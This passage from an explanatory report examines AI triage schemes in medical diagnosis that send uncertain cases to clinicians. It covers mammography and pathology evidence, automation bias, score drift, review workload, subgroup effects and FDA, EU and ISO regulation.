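| Finding recorded, score of 60 to 65 percent | 48% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 62% | 66% |

(The accuracy figures cover only findings on which experts usually agree.)

The first two rows show that a cut-off can affect decisions even when clinicians see the exact number. Radiologists who saw the output immediately were more than twice as likely to record a finding when the score was just above 60 percent as when it was just below, although the scores differed by only a few points. Reading the case before seeing the output reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

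Radiologists who read first seem to have been slightly less affected by the model's errors, but they also benefited less when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 90 percent, compared with 91 percent for the others and 94 percent for the model alone. With so few participants, these differences may be due to chance. Reading first took no longer on average.

The radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were 5 percent of the answers that disagreed with the model. These radiologists were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the model. The students in the knee experiment, who also answered first, changed 243 of 2,550 diagnoses, so people with less experience may be more willing to reconsider.

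A clinic that adopts this order should therefore probably send important disagreements to a second reader automatically. This makes most sense for clear results, where a disagreement suggests that either the model or the clinician has made a serious mistake. In the review band, the clinician could read the case first and then see the probability. That would keep the number from influencing the first reading and still let the clinician apply the patient's own threshold. This combination needs its own test, because the veterinary experiment compared the two orders across all cases, not just those in a review band.

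### Can training help?

Experience with clinical decision support tools may make deferral messages safer. Among clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment who had never used such a tool in practice, the share of sick patients left untreated was 13 percentage points higher with the message than without AI. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. The experienced group included more physicians, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since the increase among all physicians was 11 points. However, only 78 clinicians had experience, and the researchers did not assign who had it, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

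Showing clinicians how a model behaves does not seem to be enough to make them combine evidence well. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists read about the model's accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60 percent had used AI in radiology before. The radiologists still combined the evidence badly, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

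Training might work better if clinicians found out what happened to their own patients. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they reject the model's output or accept it over their own judgment, so that after a year they know where the model fails in their department. They would also need the final diagnoses, because otherwise the notes would only show how often they disagreed with the model.

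A hospital could give similar feedback on deferred cases. During training, it could tell a clinician that 30 of the last 100 patients in the review band had the disease, and that the clinician sent 12 of those 30 home. The clinician would learn that a deferral does not mean the patient is healthy, and could check whether they have been acting as if it does. Jabbour and colleagues also think formal training could reduce the extra undertreatment, but they have not tested it.

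## What happens to missed disease and workload when bands route cases?

The reader experiments measured individual decisions. A clinic considering a three-band scheme also needs to know how many patients with the disease the whole pathway misses, how many healthy people it recalls, and how much work it leaves for clinicians.

Some researchers estimate these totals with a retrospective simulation, in which they run the software on old images and work out what would have happened if it had routed the cases. This lets them compare many cut-offs on the same patients. But, as in the CoDoC study, the clinicians' readings come from a time when they read every case. And if the software would have recalled a woman but the clinicians did not, nobody investigated her at the time, so researchers learn of a cancer only if it was found later.

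In an observational study, clinicians use the software on real patients, but these patients may differ from those assessed without it. A randomised trial removes that difference by assigning patients by chance. It can show that a package of changes altered the results, but usually not which change was responsible. The largest studies of all three kinds are in breast screening, where European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading).

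### A Dutch simulation of hybrid reading

In August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center published a simulation of something close to a true three-band scheme. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, says that they used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 Dutch women. They chose the cut-offs on half the women and tested them on the other half. The scheme has four steps:

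1. The program gives each examination a score for the probability of cancer.
2. It also takes the mean score for the most suspicious region and calculates the entropy of that mean.
3. If the entropy is above a limit, two radiologists read the examination as usual.
4. If the entropy is below the limit, the program decides alone. It recalls the woman if her score is above a threshold and clears her if it is not.

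Since entropy peaks at 50 percent, this rule amounts to a review band centred on a regional score of 50 percent. Verboom argues that a probability alone is often a poor guide to certainty, but the best of the eight uncertainty measures her team tested is calculated from the averaged probability (HealthDay, *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload*, 2025). That result fits the thyroid study, where distance from 0 or 100 percent identified errors better than disagreement among networks did.

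| Per 1,000 examinations | Double reading | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 1,000 | 619 |
| Women recalled | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 6.6 |

(Some news reports garble these figures. AuntMinnie gives the recall and detection rates as 23.6 and 6.6 percent, ten times too high, and AJMC's *AI-assisted mammography practical applications* gives the remaining workload as 6.19 percent instead of 61.9.)

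The difference in detection was at most about four cancers in the test half. Double reading had found only about 140 cancers in that half, so the study can't rule out a somewhat larger loss in a whole screening programme.

Among the women whose cancers were found at screening, the AI confidently cleared one, the woman with ductal carcinoma in situ mentioned earlier. She was 52 and had calcium deposits in her right breast. The AI gave her a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57. The first radiologist had also rated the breast normal, but the second found it suspicious, and the screening programme recalled her after arbitration. Two women with invasive cancers also scored below the recall threshold, at 40 and 44, but their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98, so the scheme would have sent their cases to radiologists.

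The program ranked cases better when its predictions were certain (AUROC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87). Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations with uncertain predictions. The review band would therefore contain the cases on which its reviewers make the most mistakes. Under the formulas given earlier, that is a reason to narrow the band. The simulation uses the radiologists' actual readings, so its totals already include those mistakes, but they don't include any change in how radiologists read once they know that a prediction was uncertain.

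The program would also have made 19 percent of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom's team suggests a variant in which the program decides alone only when it classifies a mammogram as normal with certainty, and radiologists read all the others. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures probably don't apply directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

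### How much work is one missed cancer worth?

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (the Norwegian study) simulated the effect of letting software clear more women. It used 122,969 past examinations and a program that scores them from 1 to 10. Examinations the software did not clear went to double reading.

| Scores that the software clears | Fewer readings | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
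|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 32 | 6.1 |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 26 | 6.0 |
| 1 to 9 | About 90% | 12 | 5.3 |

Clearing scores 1 to 5 saves 1,000 readings per 1,000 women and misses about 0.1 cancers, or one cancer for every 10,000 readings saved (very approximate, because the rates are rounded). Extending the band to 9 saves another 800 readings but misses another 0.7 cancers, or one for roughly every 1,100 readings. A programme could reasonably accept the first trade and refuse the second. It would also have to count the avoided recalls, since most recalled women do not have cancer.

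The detection rates could also be too low. Some women had cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds, and the software would have sent some of those women to a consensus meeting. If radiologists had found all of those women's cancers there, detection would have been 6.3 per 1,000 in the second row and 5.6 in the third, but we can't determine from a simulation whether they would have.

Another simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the scheme on which the German study below is based. The program was 2.6 percentage points less sensitive than a single radiologist when it read every mammogram alone. When it decided only the 63 percent of cases on which it was most confident and left the rest to the radiologist, the combination was 2.6 points more sensitive than the radiologist alone. Which cases the program decides can therefore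 matter more than its average accuracy.

Simulation results also depend on the thresholds working the same way on new images as on old ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography program on 115,973 old British mammograms, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live scores had a different distribution, which the old images could not have revealed, and the thresholds needed recalibrating.

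### PRAIM: a "normal" label and a safety net

PRAIM is an observational study in the German screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report results for 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, sorts mammograms into three groups, but two radiologists still read every one:

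- It labels the least suspicious mammograms, a little under 60 percent, as "normal" in the radiologist's list.
- It marks about 1.5 percent as highly suspicious, but keeps this hidden at first. If the radiologist reads such a mammogram and finds nothing, the "safety net" shows an alert with the suspicious region, and the radiologist can change the decision or reject the alert.
- For the rest, it shows no prediction.

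In a true three-band scheme, the first group would go home and the second would be recalled without a radiologist's decision. Here, the software gives no patient a definite result, so its coverage is zero.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

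These figures depend heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, and some read the "normal" ones with it and switched to another viewer for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, and recall was 44.5 with it and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data by each team's tendency to use the software and by whether the mammogram had a "normal" prediction. A check with a placebo intervention found almost no effect, which is reassuring. Still, more than half of the estimated gain in detection comes from the adjustment, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of similar size.

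About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ. Some of these early cancers would never have caused harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

The safety net seems to have contributed substantially to cancer detection. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same women. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected involved cancer.

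### Cancers labelled "normal"

The software computed its predictions for every woman in PRAIM but showed them only to radiologists using its viewer. This lets us compare what radiologists found in mammograms the software labeled "normal" when they could see that label and when they couldn't.

| Mammograms the software considered normal | Software in use | Not in use |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
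| Women recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

At the rate in the second column, radiologists using the software would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Perhaps the label made them less careful, as in the automation bias experiments. But they recalled slightly more of these women, and different radiologists contributed to the two columns, so the difference may have another cause. Even if the label led them to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 found after safety-net alerts.

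Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no one had read the "normal" mammograms. Compared with ordinary double reading, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7 percent and recalls by 15 percent, while detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher. In the group that used the software, screening would have missed the 20 cancers in the table, out of 1,679. To find those 20, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women, or 95 for each cancer.

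This favours letting the software clear mammograms on its own, but the calculation is a simulation based on real screening data. It counts only cancers that radiologists found. Cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed will appear during the two to three years of follow-up, so the false omission rate of the "normal" label is unknown until then.

The workload figure also needs correcting, because removing the easy cases saves less time than their number suggests. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram labeled "normal" and 67 seconds on any other. In the group that used the software, 59 percent of mammograms had that label, but by these averages they took only about 46 percent of the reading time. The same problem probably applies to the 38 percent reduction in the Dutch simulation.

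### MASAI: one radiologist or two

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist reads those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists see the score. For scores of 8 or higher, they can also see marks on suspicious regions, which they turn on after a first look. They are supposed to recall women in the top 1 percent unless the finding is obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

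The three studies route mammograms quite differently.

| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch simulation | Software clears | Two radiologists | Software recalls |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, "normal" label | Two radiologists, no prediction shown | Two radiologists, alert if one finds nothing |
| MASAI | One radiologist | One radiologist, with marks for scores of 8 and 9 | Two radiologists, with marks |

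In MASAI, at least one radiologist reads every mammogram, and a single cut-off score determines how many do. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The other 10 to 13 percent were in the score range that one radiologist reads in MASAI. In the Norwegian simulation, clearing that group without a reader missed about 13 percent of the cancers that screening had detected.

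*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports that result.

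| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. This is the strongest evidence so far that a score can safely be used to decide how much attention radiologists give a mammogram.

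The evidence on interval cancers is less clear than some reports suggest. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and narrowly did.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them earlier may help those women. Some might never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these possibilities.

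The rise in sensitivity has the same limitation, because sensitivity in the trial is detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers. If AI had found the 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 to 78.4 percent.

The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. Radiologists in the AI group saw scores and marks that the control group didn't, which may explain most of the extra detection. Most of the saved work came from single reading. A programme that copied the routing but left out the marks could get worse results.

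Neither ScreenTrustCAD nor AI-STREAM tested a system in which no one reads the clear negatives and radiologists read a middle band. In ScreenTrustCAD, as described by Ciurescu and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), and AI alone found nearly as many (0.98). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8 percent.

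### PANProfiler: a test with three results

PANProfiler Colorectal, a British product already on the market, gives three results. It examines digital images of stained bowel cancer tissue and predicts whether the tumour has a defect in DNA repair, which affects the choice of treatment and can point to an inherited condition. The result is "unstable" if the program predicts the defect, "stable" if it predicts no defect, and "indeterminate" if the prediction is too uncertain. Indeterminate cases can go to the usual laboratory test instead of to a doctor for review.

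The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, includes a chapter by Panakeia, the program's manufacturer. In a blinded test on 2,636 slides from 791 patients in Leeds, the program had an accuracy of 94.36 percent and a coverage of 80.01 percent, which the chapter calls the "test replacement rate". The chapter describes this coverage as a definitive result in 80 percent of "cases" but does not specify whether a case is a slide or a patient.

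The arithmetic settles it. No whole number of patients out of 791 gives 80.01 percent, but 2,109 slides out of 2,636 does. The other published percentages then match these counts:

| Result | Slides | Agrees with the laboratory | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1,722 | 1,716 | 6 (0.3%) |
| Unstable | 387 | 274 | 113 (29.2%) |
| Indeterminate | 527 | No result | No result |

The accuracy of 94.36 percent is 1,990 correct results out of 2,109, which excludes the indeterminate slides. Of all 2,636 slides, 75.5 percent got a correct definite result, 4.5 percent got a wrong one and 20 percent were indeterminate. The accuracy figure also combines two results that are not equally reliable, since "stable" is almost always right and "unstable" is wrong nearly three times in ten.

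The counts are of slides, so they don't show how many patients got a definite result. There were more than three slides per patient, and results can differ between slides from the same patient. Patients with more slides also count for more, and errors on slides from the same tumour are unlikely to be independent, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. 360Dx's *Panakeia's AI Tech Shows High Agreement With Molecular Tests in Colorectal Cancer* reported an earlier result as identifying "which patients" had the defect 94 percent of the time, but that figure also counted slides and left out the indeterminate ones.

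The earlier result comes from *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* (Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues, 2025), which tested 3,576 slides from three parts of the United Kingdom.

| Source of slides | Slides | Coverage | Accuracy of definite results |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 3,124 | 88.4% | 94.1% |
| Northern Ireland | 398 | 71.4% | 93.3% |
| Wales | 54 | 94.4% | 84.3% |

Wales had the highest coverage and the lowest accuracy. It was also the only source for which the researchers hadn't set local cut-offs, because it had too few slides. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat high coverage as good in itself. The researchers excluded 1,234 of the 4,810 images they received, some for poor quality or too little tumour and others because there was no laboratory result to compare with. A hospital would still have to deal with the poor-quality slides, so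 its coverage could be lower.

### An update that raised coverage

Panakeia also compared two versions of the program on a smaller set of slides from Leeds. Accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 95.4 percent, but coverage rose from 53.5 to 80.6 percent.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 551 | 545 |
| Correct definite results | 274 (49.7%) | 419 (76.9%) |
| Wrong definite results | 21 (3.8%) | 20 (3.7%) |
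| Indeterminate | 256 (46.5%) | 106 (19.4%) |

The new version gave correct results for about 145 more slides without making more errors, a large improvement that the two accuracy figures alone don't show. Conversely, an update that returned "indeterminate" more often could raise accuracy while sending far more work to the laboratory.

The comparison is imperfect because Panakeia tightened its quality criteria for slides between versions. Bass and colleagues also appear to have used these slides to choose the model and its cut-offs, which would tend to inflate the results. But coverage was also 80 percent in the larger blinded test, so most of the gain is probably real.

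### What a study should report

A system can easily improve its accuracy on definite results by giving fewer of them. Suppose system A gives definite results for 50 percent of cases and is right in 98 percent of those, while system B gives them for 90 percent and is right in 96 percent. Which system leads to more correct diagnoses depends on how accurately the reviewer diagnoses the remaining cases.

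| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy of definite results | 98% | 96% |
| Whole pathway, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Whole pathway, if reviewers are right 99% of the time | 98.5% | 96.3% |

A study of a three-band scheme should therefore report at least three things:

1. **Coverage**, as a share of all the cases that arrive. Cases the software can't process belong in the total. In MASAI, the software failed on 342 mammograms, and Hernström and colleagues kept those women in the AI group although they got ordinary double reading.
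2. **Errors in each clear band**, as the false omission rate of clear negatives and the false discovery rate of clear positives. Both should come with counts and the prevalence of disease, and with a statement of whether they refer to images or patients.
3. **Missed disease and false alarms for the whole pathway**, including the reviewers' own mistakes on deferred cases, compared with current practice. The work that remains should be in hours as well as cases.

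For PANProfiler, we can estimate the third item from the slide counts if we treat the laboratory test as always right. (It isn't, so some of the 119 disagreements may be the laboratory's errors.)

| Pathway | Slides needing a laboratory test | Wrong final results |
|---|---|---|
| Test every slide | 2,636 (100%) | 0 |
| Accept "stable" and "unstable", test the rest | 527 (20.0%) | 119 (4.5%) |
| Accept only "stable", test the rest | 914 (34.7%) | 6 (0.2%) |

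Testing the "unstable" slides as well would add 387 laboratory tests and prevent 113 errors, or about one for every three or four tests. On these figures, a hospital should probably use the program to rule out the defect and laboratory tests to confirm it.

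## How do these schemes fail in use, and what do regulators require?

Studies usually test a three-band scheme for a limited time with one version of the software. In daily use, the scanners, patients, staff and software all change, but the two cut-offs stay the same until someone moves them.

### The scores shift and the cut-offs don't

Suppose a clinic uses the review band from 4 to 39 percent, and a new scanner changes image contrast enough to shift every logit by 0.5.

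| Patient's actual risk | Displayed if logits rise by 0.5 | Displayed if logits fall by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (should be clear negative) | 4.9%, review | 1.8%, clear negative |
| 6% (should be review) | 9.5%, review | 3.7%, clear negative |
| 30% (should be review) | 41%, clear positive | 21%, review |
| 45% (should be clear positive) | 57%, clear positive | 33%, review |

Staff will probably notice a rise in scores, because more patients get positive results or need a review. A fall in scores is more dangerous. Most patients have low scores, so the review list gets shorter, and the patients at 6 percent go home without anyone looking at their images. The clinic may not learn of the error until some of them come back with symptoms.

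In the British screening programme described earlier, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the recall rate, even though the AI program itself had not changed. A new mix of patients can have a similar effect. If the disease becomes rarer or more common, the probabilities also need the prevalence correction.

A more recent example comes from the AI Airlock, where the British regulator (the MHRA) and manufacturers test how existing rules work for AI devices. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes Octopath, a research tool for analysing cancer tissue. Its sensitivity was about 91 percent but varied notably from week to week. The case study attributes this to changes in the patient population, though chance could also explain some of it. If a laboratory had 50 positive cases a week, a tool with a constant sensitivity of 91 percent would score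 between about 83 and 99 percent in most weeks.

A clinic can detect many shifts sooner, without waiting for diagnoses, by counting how many cases fall in each band. With 10,000 cases a month and 15 percent in the review band, the weekly share would normally vary by chance between about 13.5 and 16.5 percent, so a week at 18 percent would be a clear warning. The clinic should count separately for each scanner and software version, because the total can hide a change on one machine.

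This check doesn't show whether the patients or the scores have changed. For a software update, the clinic can run both versions on the same stored images and count how many patients cross each cut-off. It can't do that for a new scanner, so it needs new cases with confirmed diagnoses. Stored images also go out of date. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in a workshop on laboratory AI warned that repeated tests on one reference dataset might miss changes over time.

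### The review band outgrows its staff

If a clinic handles 10,000 cases a month, widening the review band from 15 to 25 percent of its cases adds 1,000 reviews a month. The added work depends on the type of review. If each takes 67 seconds, the time German radiologists spent on a mammogram without a "normal" label, the total is about 19 hours. If each is a 15-minute appointment, the total is 250 hours.

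Suppose the clinic has enough staff for 1,800 reviews a month. It can keep up with 1,500 cases a month, but if 2,500 arrive, the backlog grows by 700 a month. After three months, 2,100 patients are waiting, and a new case has to wait about five weeks. For some of these patients, that delay can do more harm than a wrong result would have done.

Review bands can grow this much. In the thyroid study, the share of images sent to review doubled when the researchers moved to a different image collection. The test used stored images, so no queue formed. However, the tuberculosis programme in Manila raised its cut-off partly because its laboratory had reached capacity.

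Raising the lower cut-off is the easiest way to shorten a queue, and it is sometimes right. When staff are fully occupied, each additional review delays another, so the best range of probabilities to send for review becomes narrower. But if the queue grew because a new scanner shifted the scores, the clinic would be choosing new cut-offs for probabilities that are no longer calibrated, so it should find out why the queue grew before changing them.

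The clinic should also decide in advance what happens to cases that nobody reviews in time. These cases should never be treated as negative by default. It would be safer to review the highest-risk patients first or borrow staff from another site. The clinic may be unable to return to working without AI by then. Participants in another Airlock workshop pointed out that hospitals may find this hard because staffing and workflows change around the AI (the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*). For example, a screening programme that has halved its radiologists' reading hours can't restore double reading in a week.

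### Deferral helps some patients more than others

A model may give many middling probabilities to patients from a group that was rare in its training data. These patients wait longer and have more tests, but a clinician sees them. It is worse if the model is confidently wrong about a group, because those cases fall in the clear bands and aren't sent to a clinician.

The invented example below has 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B. The system defers 20 percent of each group.

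| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results with no deferral | 90 of 900 (10%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |
| Deferred cases the model had wrong | 63 of 180 | 4 of 20 | 67 of 200 |
| Wrong definite results after deferral | 27 of 720 (4%) | 31 of 80 (39%) | 58 of 800 (7%) |

Average accuracy improves and both groups have the same deferral rate, but the results the model still gives for group B become less reliable. This is because the model was usually right about the group B patients it deferred, while most of its errors had high confidence scores and so were not deferred. If clinicians are right on fewer than 80 percent of the deferred cases in group B, that group has more errors than it would without deferral.

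In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones and colleagues at Stanford University tested deferral on five collections of images and text, including chest X-rays. Deferring more cases raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and it lowered accuracy for some groups. The problem was worst when the model had learned a misleading shortcut, such as treating a medical device visible on an X-ray as a sign of disease.

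The tuberculosis software in Maputo missed half the cases among people with advanced HIV disease, whose X-rays often lack the usual signs of tuberculosis. If patients with low scores had been cleared without review, those people would have gone home. For a group like this, the safest rule may be to have a clinician see everyone, whatever their score.

DeepX, another product in the Airlock, helps decide which skin lesions need urgent attention, and it raises a similar concern about skin colour. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, and the MHRA warns that acceptable overall performance can hide worse performance for patients with darker skin. Workshop participants discussed retraining with foreign or synthetic images, but they worried that synthetic images could amplify bias. Retraining to improve results for one group can also worsen them for another.

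To find these problems, a clinic has to report coverage, the error rate in each clear band, and missed disease, including reviewers' mistakes, separately for each group. The example shows that equal deferral rates are not enough. Collecting enough cases is slow for small groups. If a group makes up 5 percent of 10,000 monthly cases and 1 percent of its members have the disease, the clinic sees five sick patients from that group a month and needs ten months to collect 50. Several hospitals could pool their results if they use the same software version and comparable scanners.

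### Review becomes a formality

Clinicians may also check a system less carefully as they get used to it being nearly always right, even if the software, patients and cut-offs stay the same. The MHRA concludes that human oversight can change over a device's life and that manufacturers should not treat it as a fixed safety control.

One example in the Airlock was TORTUS, which writes notes from consultations. Its precision in real use was 0.989, so a doctor would see about 90 correct items for every wrong one. Workshop participants thought such reliability could make users less careful. They had similar concerns about Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that summarises patient records for clinicians to check and edit.

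These are informed opinions, since the Airlock did not measure how carefully anyone reviewed the output over several years. Neither product is a diagnostic classifier. But the concern is consistent with the automation bias experiments.

The Airlock reports discuss several signals that a hospital could monitor, all of which can mislead.

| Signal | Possible warning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
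| Time spent on each review | Falling times | Clinicians have become quicker, or the cases are easier |
| Depth of edits to AI-written text | Fewer or smaller corrections | The software has improved |
| Feedback from users | Fewer ratings and comments | Users are busy or have nothing new to report |
| Agreement with the AI | Clinicians almost never disagree | The AI is almost always right |

The MHRA's workshop participants accepted that changes in review time and feedback need careful interpretation. Agreement between clinician and model is also hard to use in a review band, because the model gives no definite result there. A hospital could instead monitor how many sick patients each clinician sends home, and could also use that figure as feedback in training.

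A more direct check is to add past cases with known diagnoses to the list. Suppose a hospital adds 30 sick patients' scans over several months and investigates if a reviewer misses seven or more. A reviewer who normally misses 10 percent would trigger an investigation by chance about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for one whose miss rate had risen to 30 percent. Reviewers should know that the hospital does this, and the software has to keep the added scans out of real patients' records.

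Sometimes a manufacturer reduces oversight on purpose. DeepX explored whether a plan approved in advance could let it remove clinicians' confirmation of the AI's results in stages. The model might stay the same, but the MHRA notes that such a change could alter the device's risk and the assumptions behind its approval. Before each stage, the manufacturer would need to know how many errors the clinicians were catching. It couldn't infer this from a low rate of corrections, which could mean either that the AI is accurate or that clinicians aren't really checking its results.

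### What the FDA's guidance covers

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians the US Food and Drug Administration regulates as a medical device. It is not legally binding, but it describes how the agency interprets the law. Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
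2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Programs that analyze X-rays, mammograms, CT scans or tissue slides fail the first criterion, so they remain devices however they display their results. The other criteria matter for software that calculates a risk from medical records.

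The 2022 version of the guidance said that a risk probability or score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. The 2026 version deletes that statement, as the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA could later withdraw this policy, because it doesn't change the definition of a device.

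The same software can come back under regulation when its output is urgent. For example, the FDA will continue to oversee software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The 2026 guidance moved its limit on time-critical software to the fourth criterion because a professional may not be able to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still doesn't explain when a decision counts as time-critical.

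The FDA also moved automation bias to the fourth criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the agency for citing only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute to support its concern about this bias. The criticism is fair, but there is much better evidence for the concern, including the experiments with radiologists described earlier.

The fourth criterion affects display design. A doctor who sees only "12 percent" has little to review, so also listing the inputs, the patients on whom the developer tested the model, and the model's known limitations gives the doctor a better chance of noticing an error. The guidance mainly covers which software counts as a device, and it doesn't set cut-offs or the width of review bands.

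### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that describe accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Neither article requires a system to display a probability.

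Most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk because device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale (Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk obligations for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the EU's device regulations are the main safeguard.

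Products already on the market by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption could discourage manufacturers from making useful updates to older products. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

The rules may change again before they apply. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit specific requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal that would make device law the main framework. The technical standards are also late. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

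### Risk management and usability tests

Manufacturers already use an international standard that applies to these problems, ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. It requires the manufacturer to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must also collect information after the device goes on sale and revise the assessment if necessary.

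One hazard of a review band is that a clinician reads "the model defers to you" as "no disease". The standard ranks a safer design above a protective measure such as an alarm, and both above a warning or training. A manufacturer should therefore try to change the label or the workflow before adding a warning to the manual.

IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, requires manufacturers to identify the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause harm, and to test the finished interface with people like its intended users. These tests are often small. With 15 participants, a misunderstanding that affects one user in five has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects one user in 50 has only a 26 percent chance. Tests of this size can reveal a confusing label, but detecting a small increase in missed disease requires a much larger reader study.

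A usability test before sale can't show how clinicians will behave after two years of correct results. The MHRA therefore wants manufacturers to monitor whether human oversight remains meaningful, especially where they rely on it to control a risk.

### When does a new threshold change the device?

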